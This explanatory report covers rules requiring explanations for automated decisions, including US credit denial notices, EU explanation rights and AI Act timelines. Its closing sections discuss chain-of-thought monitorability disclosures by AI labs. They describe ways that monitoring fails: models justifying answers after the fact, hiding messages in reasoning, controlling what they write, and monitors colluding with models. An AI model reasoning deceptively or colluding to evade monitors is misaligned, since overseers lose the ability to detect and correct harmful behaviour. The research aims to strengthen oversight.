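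## What laws, buyers and laboratories now ask models to justify

The law already requires reasons for some automated decisions, most clearly in consumer lending. The rules described here require an explanation that a person can read, but none requires a certificate that a program could check. The person who receives the explanation usually has no way to test whether it is true.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

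A US lender has to give specific reasons when it refuses a credit application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, explained how the duty applies to lenders that use complex models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022).

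The lender has to name the principal reasons, and they must be factors it actually considered or scored. It can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score, or tick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form when the real one isn't listed. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted.

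Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination and to let people correct mistakes. An applicant who learns that the reason was a missed payment can check the record for an error.

The CFPB concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for its decisions, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. This could reduce capability, because a lender would have to give up a more accurate model if nobody could explain its decisions.

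The CFPB withdrew both that 2022 circular and a later one on the sample forms on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor had criticized the later circular for "overt suspicion towards AI" in *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal notice doesn't dispute anything in the guidance.

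The Act itself requires specific reasons, so neither withdrawing guidance nor changing Regulation B can remove that duty. NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries* lists one such change as taking effect on 21 July 2026. The withdrawal removed an official warning that complexity is no excuse, and probably some fear of enforcement. The CFPB may have restored the warning since. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026, again holds lenders that use complex models responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. But the description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two.

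### Turning a score into a reason

A decision made by even a simple scoring system doesn't always have one true principal reason. In a hypothetical example, a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone who scores at least 60.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 12 | 13 |
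| Existing debt | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 64 | 62 |

This person's largest shortfall is in income when compared with all applicants and in debt when compared with those who just passed, at 10 points in each case. Both reasons describe the score accurately, and the CFPB's circular doesn't specify which comparison to use.

Complex models add a further difficulty, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. *Shapley values* are a common way to divide responsibility among factors. To calculate them, one starts with a typical approved applicant, switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each factor causes. Suppose lender A refuses people only if they have both a low income and high debts, while lender B refuses anyone with either. For an applicant with both problems, the second factor switched always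 causes lender A's refusal, and the first always causes lender B's. Each factor comes first in half of the orders, so both factors get half the responsibility at both lenders. Yet the applicant could satisfy lender A by fixing either problem, but would have to fix both to satisfy lender B.

With a large model, lenders often can't try every order, so they estimate. The CFPB warned that such after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model and that lenders have to validate them, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

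The SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes several recent academic criticisms. Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong, and a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". These criticisms address what the methods can establish, not how often lenders' notices name the wrong factor. To measure that, an auditor would need access to the models to test whether changing the named factor changes the decision.

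The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

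An accurate reason for denying credit may also hide unfair lending. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that cites rental history could be correct and still not tell the applicant that the history can be such a proxy.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Customers can check the data against their own records, but they still can't see what the model did with it.

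### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law provides a right to an explanation in at least three places. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A dispute over a phone contract worth ten euros a month has clarified what that right requires. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak, and she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating.

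The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). According to SmarterArticles, a firm must also describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation doesn't meet that standard. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the example above, such an explanation would distinguish lender A from lender B, which the Shapley values did not.

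Firms can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling the method a trade secret. A firm that believes it has a secret to protect must give the information to a data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The authority or court could then compare the explanation with the material behind it. Accuracy was an issue in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and the judgment's headnote lists "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects. But such checks probably happen only when someone contests an explanation, and Mondaq expects them to burden the authorities.

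The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, the court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role, so a scoring firm can't always avoid the duty by saying that the lender made the decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, goes further and covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

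The third right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring and for assessing credit. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the organization using the system must give this explanation, while the provider only has to supply the information needed for it.

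The start date of this right is not entirely clear. *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Article 86 isn't among the exceptions in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and those that require providers to supply information, don't apply to these systems until 2 December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before then. This is an inference from the text, and a court might disagree.

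The last column of this table is also partly inference, from the information and powers that each rule gives.

| Rule | What the person gets | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The principal reasons | The applicant can check the facts; an examiner or court with access to the model could check the reasons |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The data that AI used | The applicant can check the data, but not how the model used it |
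| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | An authority or court, if there is a dispute |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and a review | Whoever carries out the review, presumably often the lender's own staff |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The applicant can only read it, unless another rule gives access |

### Aircraft, medical devices and public buyers

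Safety regulators can keep a product off the market, so they have more power to demand strong evidence. In the EU, much of what they will require of machine-learned components comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These include requirements for risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy. A manufacturer can meet them with documents and tests, without a formal proof.

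Civil aviation keeps its own certification authorities. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's requirements into account. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that AI in medical devices stays under the high-risk regime and must comply by 2 August 2028.

CompCert's qualification showed that aviation authorities will give credit for a proof, but that proof covers a compiler, which people could specify exactly. No comparable specification exists for a network that recognises runways or tumours, so a proof would probably have to cover something narrower, such as a separate program that keeps the network's commands within fixed limits.

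The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late, according to its recitals. The National Law Review notes that the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, were delayed from August 2026 to December 2027.

The same regulation narrows what counts as a safety component. Whether a system qualifies depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. A system meant only to assist users or improve performance doesn't count, even if it is part of a regulated product. This exempts trivial features from the requirements, but gives manufacturers a reason to describe a borderline system as one that only assists users.

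Government buyers could require more than the law does, as the US Defense Department did with the Orange Book security standard and the Ada programming language. It is unclear whether any now requires machine-checked evidence about an AI system.

### What laboratories disclose about reasoning

No law described above requires a language model's chain of thought to be readable. Developers voluntarily publish some evidence about readability, mostly in the *system cards* that accompany new models. Davies and Bearman (2026) propose a standard set of disclosures in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They argue that monitoring works only if five conditions hold, and choose one indicator for each.

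| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning moves into hidden states | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The text drifts into a private shorthand | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | The model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards | Scores on several tests of faithfulness |
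| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| The text adds something to watching the model's actions | The advantage shrinks | Detection rates with actions only, reasoning only and both |

The third condition needs several tests because text can be unfaithful in different ways. Researchers test for justifications written after the fact by finding a factor that demonstrably influenced the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They can also alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected. If it doesn't, the text may matter less than it seems to. They look for hidden messages by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried information a reader couldn't see.

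Davies and Bearman chose the five indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness, ease of verification and other qualities. They then compared the list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five indicators, but each indicator appeared in at least one company's publications. The results are hard to compare because the companies use different tests and definitions. For instance, all three measure legibility in some way, but only Google DeepMind reports it in the proposed form.

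The companies have published unwelcome findings about their own models. Besides OpenAI's admission about GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible and informative. OpenAI and Anthropic also report that their newest models are better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, Astra substantially and Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly. Google DeepMind found no such increase in Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model would probably need this ability to mislead deliberately through its reasoning, but it won't necessarily use it that way.

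Reporting these results falls short of promising to keep reasoning readable. The statements on outside access that Davies and Bearman cite also leave the companies plenty of discretion. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such details could leak. In one pilot assessment, participating developers shared their internal models' raw reasoning with METR under agreed terms.

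Ordinary users often see less of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed them a model-written summary instead of the raw text. Users can't compare the summary with the original, so they can't use it to inspect the reasoning. People who run an open-weight model can read everything it writes, though the text may still not reflect how the model reached its answer.

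### Who gains from a justification that someone can check

Companies have two main reasons to withhold raw reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access only for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. The EU court's solution for trade secrets similarly lets an authority examine material that the customer never sees. Both arrangements protect the secret but require users to trust whoever examines it.

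Liability gives lenders a reason to produce a notice for every refusal, but a much weaker reason to make it accurate, because a missing notice is easy to prove, while proving that a notice named the wrong factor requires access to the model. A lender that wanted to save money could comply in form only by keeping its most accurate model, running a standard explanation tool and sending out whatever reasons it produced. Neither the lender nor the applicant might know how often those reasons were wrong. How many lenders do this is unknown. Regular audits would strengthen the incentive to be accurate, because lenders would risk being caught giving wrong reasons.

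So far, the main pressure on AI developers is reputational. Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosures will assure each company that its competitors are also making sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. They admit that publicity may not be enough, since OpenAI drew heavy criticism for Astra's lower monitorability but released the model anyway.

Credit law applies to the lender whichever model it uses, so switching to an open-weight model doesn't remove the duty to give reasons. A rule that made AI companies preserve readable reasoning would be easier to escape. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern models while they are in use, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, but many become less effective when people run models on their own hardware. Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against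 a technically capable state that runs the model itself.
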